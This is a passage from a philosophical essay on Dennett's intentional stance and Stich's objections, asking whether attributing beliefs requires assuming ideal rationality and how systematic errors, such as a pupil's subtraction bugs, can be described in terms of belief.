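Dennett also wrote that the assumptions behind intentional explanation "put prediction of lapses in principle beyond its scope." He acknowledged in a footnote that people predict lapses all the time. For example, an adviser might tell a chess player that her opponent will forget about her knight as soon as she moves her queen. In Dennett's view, this prediction rests on a loose generalisation about the weaknesses of one player or of people at large. It uses the language of remembering and forgetting,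 but supporting it rigorously would turn it into a prediction from the design or physical stance.

It is hard to see why better evidence should have this effect. Suppose the adviser has records of 200 games. The opponent overlooked a knight in 60 of the 80 games in which a queen had just moved, and in only 10 of the other 120. The records give the generalisation fairly good support, but it is still about what the opponent notices and forgets, and the adviser still knows nothing about how his memory works. Dennett could reply that any rule about a player's characteristic failings is already a claim about his design. That would protect the hard line, but mostly because its defender had decided not to count any successful prediction of an error as an intentional-stance prediction. Stich notes that by 1981 Dennett had retreated a little from the footnote.

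### A boy, an astronaut and a bar of chocolate

Stich's best-known example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. If Dennett is right about the order in which people revise their assumptions, Stich should first suspect that the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. Stich instead first assumes that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head. He says the same of adults who fail the difficult puzzles in psychologists' reasoning experiments.

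The example is meant to show that people are quick to blame the reasoning when the mistake is familiar. Stich thinks Dennett was misled by focusing on strange mistakes, which people do first try to explain by an unexpected belief or motive. People may start with the most likely explanation, as with the walk past the doughnut shop. Children often get subtraction wrong but rarely misunderstand what a quarter is worth.

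Stich offers two explanations for why an astronaut has set his spacecraft's controls wrongly and sent it into a dangerous spin. The on-board computer may have been down, and the astronaut made a mistake when he calculated the setting by hand. Or he may have known that he was in the gravitational field of an asteroid, which he could see through the window, and forgotten to allow for it. Both explanations are ordinary, and both describe a man who fails to believe something that follows from his other beliefs. If ideal rationality were part of what belief means, neither explanation would make sense.

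The two stories also affect how other people judge him. Someone who hears the first may think he needed more practice at arithmetic, and someone who hears the second will call him absent-minded. Stich argues that people could hardly get along with one another if they gave up such explanations, because they use them to decide whom to blame and whom to excuse. Nobody at the inquiry could supply the hard line's alternative, a description of the mechanism in the astronaut's head.

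Stich makes a similar case about desires. A man knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout, so he buys it and eats it. Another man collects spiders, though he finds them neither valuable nor pretty. He hates the heat, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one more species. The first man's desire is irrational, and although the second man's isn't, it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want the spider. If people had only the desires they ought to have, neither man would want what he does.

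The spider collector is a weak counterexample, because Dennett allows unusual desires if they have a special history, and a hobby has one. The man with the allergy is a stronger counterexample. Most people like chocolate, so his desire needs no special explanation, but he eats it knowing it will make him miserable. An interpreter can easily describe him as giving in to temptation, which describes a failure of reasoning or planning in terms of belief and desire.

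Psychologists had been collecting predictable departures from the standards of good reasoning, and they described nearly all of them in terms of what people believed and inferred. Stich also argues that if only ideally rational systems have beliefs, these descriptions are incoherent, and so is the whole field of study.

### Oscar, Otto and the limits of excuse

Oscar is a safety engineer whose job is to stop factory operations that might cause an explosion. One day there is an explosion, and three years later he has to explain himself to a board of inquiry. An expert testifies that the data Oscar had at the time logically entail a certain equation, and every competent safety engineer knows that this equation indicates danger. But nobody could have derived the equation then, because the derivation needs a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident.

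The board should obviously excuse him. Yet an ideally rational Oscar would have believed the equation as soon as he had the data, because it follows from them. He would then have known about the danger and done nothing. This is the strongest of Stich's cases against the idea that people believe everything their beliefs imply, because a board that accepted the idea would have to convict an innocent man.

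Otto, a junior employee at the factory, has a simpler job. He has to memorise a short list of instructions, one of which is to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto doesn't order one. The board will hold him responsible if he was asleep, hadn't learned the list or had some sinister motive. Suppose he says instead that he had learned the list, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Stich thinks nobody would accept this as an excuse, or even know quite what to make of it.

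Oscar and Otto each failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. An ideal reasoner would have drawn both conclusions at once, so by that standard the two failures are alike. Ordinary people, however, see an enormous difference between them. Stich explains this by saying that people measure others against themselves, not an ideal. The interpreter imagines being in Oscar's position and finds that he would have missed the equation too. He imagines being in Otto's position and can't see how he could have failed to act, so he looks for a hidden belief or motive. On this account, intentional description does eventually break down, as Dennett observed, but it does so when the subject's failings stop resembling the interpreter's own.

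Stich credits the philosopher W. V. Quine with the idea that interpreters imagine themselves in the other person's position. Dennett had claimed Quine as an ally because Quine held that a translation that makes foreigners contradict themselves is probably a bad one. Stich replies that Quine meant *obvious* contradictions. People commit subtle ones all the time, and a translator who removed them all would make the foreigners seem more logical than the translator is.

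The weakness of this account is that interpreters differ. Many drivers have seen a fuel gauge on empty, known what it meant and driven past the petrol station. A board member who has done that may find Otto easier to understand than Stich does, and one who has frozen in an emergency may find him very easy to understand. What a person believes would then depend partly on the interpreter's own failings. Stich accepts a good deal of this parochialism. But the account gives little help to an interpreter faced with a very unfamiliar reasoner, since it predicts only that the interpreter will find the case baffling.

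### Dennett's reply

Dennett gave up part of the ideal in his reply to Stich, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), which became chapter 4 of *The Intentional Stance*. He now said that rationality does not require believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Oscar shows what is wrong with that requirement, and people plainly learn new things by working out consequences they hadn't believed before. Dennett also said that rationality does not require perfect consistency. Discovering a contradiction is a reason for alarm, but a creature that mainly hunted for contradictions would have no time for anything else.

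Dennett refused to replace that definition with another. He wanted to use "rational" as a general word of approval for good thinking. Logic and decision theory would then have roughly the authority of a good dictionary. People consult it when they criticise someone's spelling, but they may also decide it is wrong. This deals with the Oscar case, but it also makes the hard line harder to apply, because an interpreter can't tell exactly where someone departs from an ideal that nobody has specified.

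He was less willing to concede the case of the lemonade seller. In his version, the sign says 12 cents a glass, the customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. When the customer points out the mistake, everyone expects the boy to look surprised, because he believes he gave the right change; to blush, because he doesn't want people to think he cheats; and to slap his forehead, because he knows perfectly well that 25 minus 12 is 13. They also expect him to hand over two more cents. So the interpreter predicts nearly everything the boy does after the mistake by treating him as rational.

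To explain the mistake, the interpreter can try to find out what the boy believed when he handed over the coins. Perhaps he thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, that he was holding a dime and three pennies, or that the price was 14 cents. The boy may not know, and if he sincerely picks one of these, the interpreter has to ask how a boy who knows his subtraction could have believed it. Dennett concluded that even close questioning may not uncover a belief that settles the matter. Interpreting someone means making sense of what he does, so an act that makes no sense can't be fitted into the interpretation. If an explanation that makes the act reasonable passes the usual tests, the act was reasonable after all, and otherwise no interpretation is settled.

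This argument moves too quickly from "no settled answer" to "no answer in terms of belief." The computer scientist John McCarthy had already raised an objection that applies here in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a response to an earlier essay. He argued that ideas such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and suffer "unjustified destruction by Socratic inquisition" when a questioner demands a precise answer for every case. The same questioning would unsettle ordinary beliefs. A customer who pays 12 cents for lemonade believes that it costs 12 cents, but nobody could say whether she believes that the price includes the paper cup. If this imprecision doesn't stop her from having an ordinary belief, it isn't a good reason to deny that the boy made an ordinary error.

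Dennett and Stich also have different boys in mind. Dennett treats the mistake as a slip in a good procedure, and takes the boy's readiness to correct it as evidence that he is basically rational. Stich's boy is not yet very good at sums. A slip gives no reason to expect another, but a boy who is bad at sums will keep giving the wrong change, more often when the sums are harder or there is a queue, and will sometimes give too much. Watching him serve ten more customers would show which description fits. If the errors recur in a pattern, Dennett was wrong to call the first one a slip, and we can predict the next ones from the fact that the boy is bad at mental arithmetic, without any account of how his brain does subtraction.

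In the same essay Dennett doubted whether anyone had found a clear case of systematic irrationality. Unlike the boy, people in psychology experiments often defend the answers that psychologists call errors, and some philosophers have defended those answers too. Dennett took this controversy as support for his view that irrationality is hard to describe straightforwardly. But people can readily admit a mistake and still repeat it. The commuter would admit every Friday evening that she left too late. She has no theory on which twenty minutes was enough, so nobody can say that she follows a rival standard of good reasoning, and her error is not a slip either, because she repeats it every week.

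Richard Dub, in his chapter of *Content and consciousness revisited* (2015), a collection of essays on Dennett's first book, reads Dennett's reply as adopting both lines. That is a fair summary if the soft line means asking less of a rational agent. Dennett accepts that sensible creatures often settle for a quick answer that is good enough, and he counts them as rational when they do. He also keeps the hard line's central claim, that behaviour cannot be described in terms of belief if it is irrational even by this easier standard. Stich meant something slightly different by the soft line, namely that an interpreter could keep a demanding standard and describe someone as falling short of it in a specified way. Lowering the standard reduces the number of errors but gives the interpreter no way to describe those that remain.

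### Belief and opinion

Dennett had another way of dealing with people who contradict themselves. In *Brainstorms*, his 1978 essay collection, he distinguished belief from *opinion*. A belief in his sense comes in degrees and shows in what a creature does, so a dog can have one. An opinion is an all-or-nothing commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, so only creatures with a language can have one. When people make up or change their minds, they are forming or changing opinions.

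The club treasurer may be committed to the sentence "The club has no debts" because he wrote it in the annual report. If he also keeps back enough money to pay the printer, his conduct shows that he believes the club owes it. The contradiction is between a sentence he stands by and a belief he acts on. He might even be committed to two contradictory sentences without having two contradictory beliefs, much as someone can sign two incompatible contracts. The interpreter uses the treasurer's opinions, the sentences he is committed to, to predict what he will say and defend in an argument, and uses his beliefs to predict what he will do with the club's money.

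The distinction between opinion and belief is useful when someone's words and actions conflict in this way, but less so when an opinion starts to guide what the person does. If the treasurer cancels the fund-raising dinner because he accepts the report's statement that there are no debts, his commitment to that sentence plays the same role as a belief, and calling it an opinion doesn't remove the conflict with Monday's cheque.

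An interpreter might say that in the commuter's opinion the walk takes thirty minutes, but that she believes it takes twenty, as shown by when she leaves the house. Her departure would then be rational. But suppose a colleague offers to bet her £50 on how long the walk will take, and she bets on thirty minutes. Betting is also an act, and a rational agent bets on what she believes, so the interpreter would have to say that she believes the walk takes thirty minutes when she bets and twenty when she leaves for the train. Even without the bet, distinguishing opinion from belief removes her inconsistency only by giving her a belief she ought not to have under Dennett's own rule for attributing beliefs, since years of Fridays have given her no reason to think the walk takes twenty minutes.

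Dub points out that Dennett was reforming the ordinary concept of belief when he introduced opinions. If a theorist may add a new kind of mental state to keep people rational, then departing from ordinary usage is no objection to another theorist who drops the requirement that they be rational. The distinction between belief and opinion has nonetheless lasted. According to the review of *Content and Consciousness Revisited* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Keith Frankish develops it into an account with two kinds of attitude, one belonging to fast processes that run without the person's involvement and the other to deliberate reasoning. Dennett endorsed this account and added that people learn deliberate reasoning from their culture.

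### From natural selection to rationality

The hard line would matter much less if people seldom departed from the ideal. Dennett thought evolution gave some reason to expect this, and in 1971 he illustrated the point by imagining a visit to a distant planet. Its inhabitants move about, multiply and react to events, but may otherwise be nothing like human beings. If natural selection has shaped them, the visitor can assume that they respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The visitor then works out what threatens and sustains them, which goals would serve their needs and what information would be useful to them. From this the visitor can attribute beliefs and desires to them and begin to predict their behavior. Dennett added that the creatures, being rational, would share our belief in the truths of logic.

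Stich reconstructs the argument in two steps and rejects both. The first is that natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs, so most of an evolved creature's beliefs will be true. The second is that if most of its beliefs are true, its ways of forming them will be mostly rational.

He replies that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs, because it favours useful ones, and false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may do best to treat everything similar as poisonous, as long as it has plenty of other things to eat. Most of the resulting beliefs would be false, but the mistakes would do little harm, and the animal would be right in the few cases where its survival depended on it.

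Dennett granted that selection may favour erring on the side of caution, but thought such cases too rare to show that most of a creature's beliefs are false. He seems to be right. An animal that is wrong about a dozen berries is still right about where the ground is, which animals are its young and where to find water, and it could hardly survive otherwise. It isn't clear that the animal has false beliefs even about the berries. It would behave the same way if it believed only that they *might* be poisonous, which is true, and sensibly avoided the risk. So the objection shows that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs, but Dennett can still reasonably presume that most beliefs about everyday matters are true.

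Stich's objection to the second step is more damaging. Even if selection favoured true beliefs, it wouldn't follow that it favours sound reasoning, because a bad rule can give the right answer most of the time in a creature's usual environment. For example, someone who judges a route by how long it took last time is generalising from a single case, which is statistically unsound, but will usually arrive on time. Stich notes that social psychologists have found many such rules, which serve people well until they apply them to unsuitable cases.

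Dennett replied that such a rule is irrational only by the standards of an introductory logic course. The economist Herbert Simon had argued that people are often right to settle for a good enough answer when a better one would take too much time or effort to find. A creature that inferred nothing without a valid proof would never be wrong, but it would soon die. This is a good defence of having the rule but not of every use of it, and the systematic errors occur in the uses that go wrong. Someone who keeps relying on last week's journey after the road has closed is making a mistake, even if the habit was sensible when she acquired it.

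The reply also revives a difficulty that Stich had anticipated. He considers whether Dennett might simply *mean* by "rational" whatever natural selection favours. Every healthy evolved creature would then be rational by definition. But nobody could use logic or decision theory to work out what a creature ought to believe, because selection sometimes favours creatures that follow neither. The interpreter would have to study the creature's body, surroundings and history, and the intentional stance was attractive because it made such study unnecessary. Dennett denied that he was defining rationality this way, and said that logic and decision theory remain useful guides even if they aren't the final authority. But they are useful only where the interpreter can expect the creature to follow them, and finding out where it doesn't takes the kind of study Stich describes.

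Stich doubts whether there is a general ideal to hold fixed. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets round. He also asks whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. If flies of that species give frogs indigestion, he asks whether the frog ought to believe that too. He says he hardly knows what these questions mean. Similar questions are easy to answer in chess and fairly easy for a commuter with a watch, so an interpreter can identify some errors without a general theory of rationality. But the hard line needs a general ideal, because it holds that intentional description ends wherever any system, whether a frog or a philosopher, departs from that ideal.

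Evolution is good evidence that an unfamiliar creature will be competent at the things that mattered to its ancestors. Dub accepts this but points out that other evidence can outweigh it, as when psychologists find that people repeatedly go wrong in some area. He concludes that researchers should discover how rational people are, rather than having to assume rationality before they can attribute any beliefs. Assuming it seems indispensable, he suggests, because calling someone irrational *without saying how* is useless for prediction. An interpreter who knows only that the commuter is irrational about time can't tell whether she will be early, late or at the wrong station, but can predict when she will reach the platform after learning that she allows ten minutes too few for any walk longer than her usual one.

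## The soft line: describing an imperfect reasoner

An interpreter who expects the commuter to allow ten minutes too few for any long walk is taking the soft line. The interpreter still treats her as acting on her beliefs and desires, but assumes a particular flaw in how she works out times. Stich calls a system described this way an imperfect intentional system. The interpreter starts from the theory of an ideally rational agent, adds specific defects of memory or reasoning, and finds out by observation which version best predicts the behavior of a given person or species.

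Stich thought the soft line clearly better than the hard line, though Dennett never endorsed it outright. The soft line would let psychologists go on describing mistakes in terms of belief, and it makes sense of the astronaut who forgot the asteroid. But it still describes every imperfect reasoner as a variation on the ideal agent. An interpreter who already has a good list of someone's defects may wonder why the ideal agent is still needed.

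### Writing down the defects

The set *T*<sub>S</sub>, which Dennett took from Vickers, provides a notation for such defects. It contains the steps by which a system *S* gets from its beliefs to new ones. Anyone who knows this set and knows that *S* believes *p* can work out what else *S* believes.

Dennett's creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects but not on others could be a gardener. He believes that a frost will kill his seedlings, hears that there will be a frost tonight, and covers them. He also believes that the bank will charge him if his account is empty, and he knows that it is empty, but he doesn't conclude that the bank will charge him. The interpreter replaces the general rule of modus ponens with one restricted to beliefs about the garden, and can then predict that he will cover the seedlings and won't move money into the account. One restriction is enough because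 his failures divide by subject. If he drew the conclusion about tomatoes but drew it about beans only in spring, and so on for other plants, the interpreter would need a separate rule for almost every case and would be doing little more than recording what he did.

Real reasoners also draw conclusions that don't follow. Dennett allowed for this when he wrote that an actual system's inference rules may not all be valid. Someone who knows that rain makes the street wet, sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained will be wrong whenever the water came from street cleaners. An imperfect reasoner's set can therefore include steps that the ideal set lacks. A missing step leaves a person without a belief, as it left Oscar without the equation, whereas an invalid step gives them a definite and often false belief, which an interpreter who knows the step can predict in detail.

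The interpreter also has some choice between attributing a rule and attributing a belief. The mouse may believe that it should avoid the left-hand hole whenever a cat is there, and apply modus ponens to that belief. Or it may have a rule that takes it directly from believing that a cat is on the left to concluding that it should avoid that side. Both versions yield the same prediction. Dennett adds, following an argument of Lewis Carroll's, that the interpreter can't turn every rule into a belief. The mouse would then need another belief about how to use the first one, and another about how to use that, and would never reach a conclusion. Any description of a reasoner must therefore include some rules, and a reasoner can go wrong because of a bad rule as well as a false belief.

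### The chess tolerance rule

Dennett doubted that anyone could justify picking out one imperfect set as *the* set for belief. He compared fixing a permitted level of human error to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with at most *k* illegal moves counts as legal. Suppose the average game in a large population of poor players contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. It would be silly to say that these people play a different game, in which *k* is 3, because that would "confuse the norm they follow with what gets by in their world."

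The players would presumably agree. If someone points out that a player has made an illegal move, the player takes it back and doesn't claim to have two more illegal moves left. Dennett thought the same was true of belief. A man who won't accept a consequence of something he has said can be criticized for it, and he can't defend himself by citing a rule that excuses him from believing it.

This is a convincing argument against lowering the standard of good reasoning to match average performance. It doesn't count against an interpreter who keeps the standard and describes how someone falls short of it. A coach might note that a player often castles out of check, which the rules forbid. Dennett held that anyone who wants to predict what the poor players actually do must stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board. But the coach's note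 is about a chess move, and it makes sense only to someone who knows the rules. The coach can use it to predict what the player will do when his king is in check and the squares beside it are empty, whether the pieces are wooden or pictures on a screen.

The note is also more useful than any value of *k*, because a list of specific defects allows predictions that a general allowance for error does not. An opponent who knows only that a player makes three illegal moves a game doesn't know which moves to watch for.

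### Standards that a finite reasoner can meet

Stich's soft line is to keep the ideal standard and list a person's departures from it. Other theorists, like Dennett in his reply to Stich, prefer a weaker standard that a creature with limited time and a limited brain could meet.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called his version *minimal rationality*. A believer must make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it, but need not make them all, because its time and abilities are limited. For example, one sure way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to draw up a truth table, with a row for every combination of true and false. Ten independent beliefs need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a trillion rows a second would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. It would therefore be unreasonable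 to call people irrational for not checking all their beliefs this way.

Minimal rationality is a plausible condition for having beliefs at all, but it is too vague to predict much. An interpreter who knows only that the gardener makes *some* appropriate inferences can't tell whether he will cover the seedlings.

Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough answer is more specific, and psychologists have developed it into *resource-rational analysis*. The analyst considers each procedure that a person could use to solve a problem and scores it by

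(expected value of the result) − (cost of the time and effort)

The rational procedure is the one with the highest score. Suppose a shopper wants to know whether she can afford the ten items in her basket. Adding the exact prices takes 60 seconds and always gives the right total. Rounding each price to the nearest pound takes 10 seconds, but the mistakes cost her an average of 30p a trip. If her time is worth a penny a second, exact addition costs her 60p and rounding costs 40p, so she ought to round. The interpreter can then predict her errors. If every item costs £1.45, she will expect to pay £10 and the bill will be £14.50.

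Here the interpreter predicts a systematic error by assuming that the shopper is rational, which is a real advantage over minimal rationality. But the method works only for errors that come from a sensible saving of effort, and an analyst can easily invent such a saving. If the shopper ignores a phone that would add up the prices for her, the analyst can suppose that she finds it a great nuisance to take out of her bag. In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett cite a list of seven kinds of constraint that theorists of economic choice had assumed to preserve the rationality of people's choices. They argue that with so many available, a theorist can explain away almost any departure from the standard. The analyst should therefore measure the effort separately, for example by timing the shopper, before using it to explain her error.

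### A pupil who never borrows

A pupil writes 52 − 37 = 25 and 403 − 128 = 325. The correct answers are 15 and 275. Her teacher suspects that she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top, and so never borrows from the next column. In the first sum, she would take 2 from 7 to get 5, and 3 from 5 to get 2. In the second, she would take 3 from 8, 0 from 2 and 1 from 4 to get 325.

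On this hypothesis, she will answer 614 − 287 with 473, when the correct answer is 327. But she will get 68 − 25 right, because no column has the larger digit at the bottom.

The teacher needs the extra problem because another faulty method fits the first two answers equally well. The pupil might borrow ten when she needs it but forget to take one from the next column, and simply copy down the bottom digit when the top digit is 0. The two methods give different answers to the new problem:

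| Problem | Correct method | Smaller from larger | Borrows but forgets to pay back; copies the digit under a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 403 − 128 | 275 | 325 | 325 |
| 614 − 287 | 327 | 473 | 437 |
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

If she writes 473, random slips are a very poor explanation. Suppose she knows the correct method but gets one digit in ten wrong, with each of the nine wrong digits equally likely. All three digits of 473 are wrong, and the chance of her making those three slips is (1/90)<sup>3</sup>, or one in 729,000. If she instead takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and slips just as often, the chance of 473 is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 per cent. Even if only one pupil in a thousand used that method, it would be a far more likely explanation than random slips.

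An odd belief is harder to exclude. Perhaps the pupil thinks that order doesn't matter in subtraction, as it doesn't in addition, so that 4 − 7 is the same as 7 − 4. If she also works column by column, she will write the same answers. But if she believes this, she should also agree that someone with four sweets can give away seven and have three left. If she laughs at this, she understands subtraction better than her written work suggests, and the fault probably lies in what she does with digits on paper. The teacher could also ask her to check her first answer by adding 25 and 37, which makes 62. This would give a pupil who had been relying on a false belief a reason to give it up, whereas one with a faulty routine might agree that 25 was wrong and do the next sum in the same way.

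*A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* similarly distinguishes faulty procedures from misconceptions, and proposes that errors due to misconceptions violate the principles of the subject. Other researchers use the words differently. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, Kurt VanLehn, who studied how children learn arithmetic, calls the faults themselves "small, local misconceptions." We again have to choose between attributing a rule and attributing a belief, and a page of wrong answers may not be enough to decide.

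### What researchers found in pupils' work

Researchers have found many errors of this kind, which they call bugs. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) developed a computer system that models an individual pupil's faulty skill. They represented the knowledge behind a skill as a network of procedures. They aimed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it.

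Researchers used the resulting programs, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY, to analyse the work of thousands of students. VanLehn reports that the early studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs, even in ordinary subtraction. The catalogue of bugs is good evidence for Stich's side of the argument. It describes precisely how students go wrong, and a teacher can use a bug's description to predict a student's answer without knowing anything about the student's brain.

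Brown and VanLehn nevertheless later called the catalogue of bugs an ad hoc theory, because they had deliberately described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find (*Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*). The catalogue explained each pupil's errors as some combination of bugs from a ready-made list. A researcher who has a long enough list and can combine its entries freely can fit almost any set of wrong answers, so a good fit to old answers is weak evidence. The prediction of 473 is therefore stronger evidence than the two answers that suggested it.

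The catalogue also did not explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn therefore tried to develop a theory that starts from the skill and predicts which bugs pupils will develop while learning it. Dennett had worried that an interpreter who records more and more imperfections ends up with a catalogue instead of an agent. A theory that generates the catalogue from a few principles would largely remove the need to list each imperfection separately, though Dennett would probably say such a theory belongs to the design stance.

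### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich prefers his own account of belief to the soft line because his account doesn't use an ideal. On this account, a speaker who says that the pupil believes that 52 − 37 is 25 means that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert it sincerely. The similarity has to extend to the inferences she would make, such as expecting 25p in change when she spends 37p out of 52p. If she would draw no such conclusions, or bizarre ones, the speaker will hesitate to say that she believes it.

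Similarity is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on what people are talking about. Stich uses this point to answer an example of Dennett's, in which Jacques shoots another Frenchman in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests Jacques, Tom reads about the crime in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but Dennett thinks they are too different to share a single inner state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the conversation at hand.

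In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise a problem for accounts of this kind. A three-year-old hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates truths that depend only on meaning from truths that depend on facts. The child thinks, apparently correctly, that his father has beliefs about this that he himself doesn't understand and couldn't express. But if attributing a belief means comparing someone's state with the state that would lie behind an assertion of one's own, the child's thought makes no sense, because he can't make the assertion. Fodor and Lepore point out that what one person can believe would then depend on what someone else can say.

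Stich's account has a further difficulty with errors. Many adults can easily describe the pupil's mistake because they remember making similar ones. But a teacher who still took the smaller digit from the larger would understand her perfectly and mark 473 as correct. The teacher's resemblance to the pupil may explain why she is easy to interpret, but it can't establish that she has made a mistake, which requires knowing how to subtract.

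### How charitable to be

The principle of charity tells interpreters to prefer attributions that make a person's beliefs mostly true and coherent. Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five versions, from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give that interpretation any special preference.
3. Call people irrational only with an empirically supported account of what they do instead of following the standard.
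4. Call people irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never call people irrational.

They think the first two are too weak to be useful and the last two would prevent researchers from discovering how people reason, so they defend the third.

An interpreter who followed the strictest version could say that the pupil makes no errors at all. On this reading, her minus sign means "write the difference between the digits in each column" rather than "subtract", and she always does that correctly. Quine similarly advised translators to suspect their own translation before accusing foreigners of contradicting themselves. Thagard and Nisbett reply that a translator may already have so much evidence about what the words mean that a contradiction is the better explanation. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used the ordinary German words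 for "and" and "not", and he meant to challenge the principle that contradictions can't be true. A translator who removed the contradiction would misrepresent him.

The evidence about the pupil is similar. She uses the minus sign as everyone else does in 7 − 2, she means to answer the question the teacher set, and she accepts the teacher's corrections. So she means subtraction and does it badly. Under the third version of the principle, the teacher would hold back from judging the pupil's reasoning after a single wrong answer. After 473, the teacher can state what the pupil does instead, and the judgement is fair.

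The philosopher Elliott Sober had defended a stronger presumption of rationality because he thought it simpler to suppose that people have a sound reasoning mechanism and that other factors occasionally interfere with it. This is reasonable if the errors are rare and scattered. But to explain the pupil's errors this way, the teacher would have to suppose that something distracts her whenever the bottom digit is larger and never at any other time. The supposedly simpler theory would need an extra cause for every error. Thagard and Nisbett make this argument about the regular mistakes that psychologists have found in adults.

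Another philosopher, Jonathan Cohen, compared reasoning with grammar. He thought that ordinary people must be competent reasoners who sometimes perform badly, just as native speakers know their language even though they sometimes garble a sentence. Thagard and Nisbett answer that people differ widely in how well they reason about statistics and that they improve with training. Methods of inference have also improved over the past 400 years, which nobody could say of English grammar. Subtraction differs from grammar even more clearly, because children aren't born knowing how to borrow.

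Thagard and Nisbett also think too much charity does harm. A teacher who insists that pupils never reason badly has no grounds for teaching them to reason better. People who assume that everyone else reasons well will tend to blame harmful decisions on selfishness when a simple mistake would explain them.

### Dropping the assumption altogether

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also reports that Richard Dub refuses to assume that people are rational. His position rules out a special principle of charity. In his view, the ordinary aims of science, such as simplicity and predictive power, are enough for an interpreter to decide when to call people rational.

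Dub imagines a linguist whose subjects accept a sentence of the form "*p* ka *q*" when they accept *p* and reject *q*. The linguist could translate "ka" as "or". The linguist could also translate it as "and" and conclude that the speakers are irrational. The principle of charity favors "or", but he thinks "or" is better simply because it predicts more. With "or", the linguist can predict how the speakers will respond to any other pair of sentences, whereas "and, but they are irrational" gives no basis for predicting what they will do next.

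Now suppose that the speakers nearly always use "ka" just as English speakers use "and", but reject any "ka" sentence that contains one particular confusing sentence. The best theory may then be that "ka" means "and" and that the confusing sentence makes them go wrong. This theory attributes an error to them and predicts exactly when they will make it. So Dub thinks an interpreter should attribute irrationality when the errors form a pattern that fits into a wider theory of how the person thinks. He compares the rationality assumption to a rule that every theory in physics must include a negatively charged particle. Physicists have excellent evidence for electrons, but they discovered them without needing such a rule.

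This is the strongest case against the ideal, and it works well for the pupil. The hypothesis that she takes the smaller digit from the larger is simple, predicts new answers and attributes a specific fault. But simplicity and prediction can't do everything Dub asks of them. A perverse pupil who wanted to get her sums wrong, but always acted against her own wishes, would try to write the correct answers, and with the same faulty method she would also write 473. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such reversed explanations predict behaviour just as well as the sensible ones and are hardly more complicated. To reject them, an interpreter has to assume that people generally do what they think will get them what they want, which is still an assumption about rationality, though a much weaker one than Dennett started with.

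### What the ideal still does

Dennett accepted that people learn a great deal about one another from experience and use what they learn to correct their attributions. In a passage that Stich quotes, he insisted that both the learning and the correction rest on "a fundamental generative and normative framework". The framework is generative because it produces predictions about situations the interpreter has never seen, and normative because it concerns what the system ought to believe and do.

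Fodor and Lepore doubt that prediction needs any such framework. A chess player may know from experience that an opponent always falls for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The player can set the trap without knowing what is wrong with the opponent's planning or how rational it is. Everyone can also predict that the moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, though psychologists aren't sure whether the illusion involves any reasoning. The predictor needs only a reliable regularity, which doesn't have to be perfect. If creatures drew the obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87 per cent of the time, attributing beliefs to them would still have some predictive value.

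Fodor and Lepore expect the reply that such predictions succeed only against a background of rationality, and they say that somebody needs to argue for it. The fork example suggests an argument. To set the trap, the player may offer a pawn, expecting the opponent to take it because he wants to win material. If the knight then attacks the opponent's queen and a rook, the player expects him to save the queen. The opponent's good sense explains both of these moves, even though his weakness explains why he doesn't see the fork coming.

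Fodor and Lepore could treat these as further regularities. In their example, a customer can predict the newspaper's arrival from the facts that the delivery boy reliably intends to bring it and that people reliably do what they intend. But if the bridge on his route closes, the observation that he always crosses it no longer helps, and the customer has to work out what a boy who knows the roads and wants to deliver the papers would do. Besides, the principle that people reliably do what they intend is already a large part of what Dennett means by rationality. So Dennett seems right that learned generalisations need a framework that can produce new predictions.

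It doesn't follow that the framework has to be *ideal*. The teacher predicts 473 by assuming that the pupil can read the numbers, knows that 7 − 4 is 3 and wants to finish the exercise. An ordinary schoolchild meets all three assumptions. An interpreter who knew nothing about children might do best to begin with an ideal reasoner and revise downward, as on Dennett's distant planet, but the teacher knows enough about children to begin much closer to the truth.

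The framework can also become less useful. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, even a person. Dennett notes that people will say the duckling "believes" this thing is its mother, but only in quotation marks. He thinks people become more guarded about attributing beliefs as behaviour becomes less adaptable. The duckling's supposed belief helps us predict little except that it will follow, whereas the pupil's faulty method is one oddity in a child who is otherwise easy to understand.

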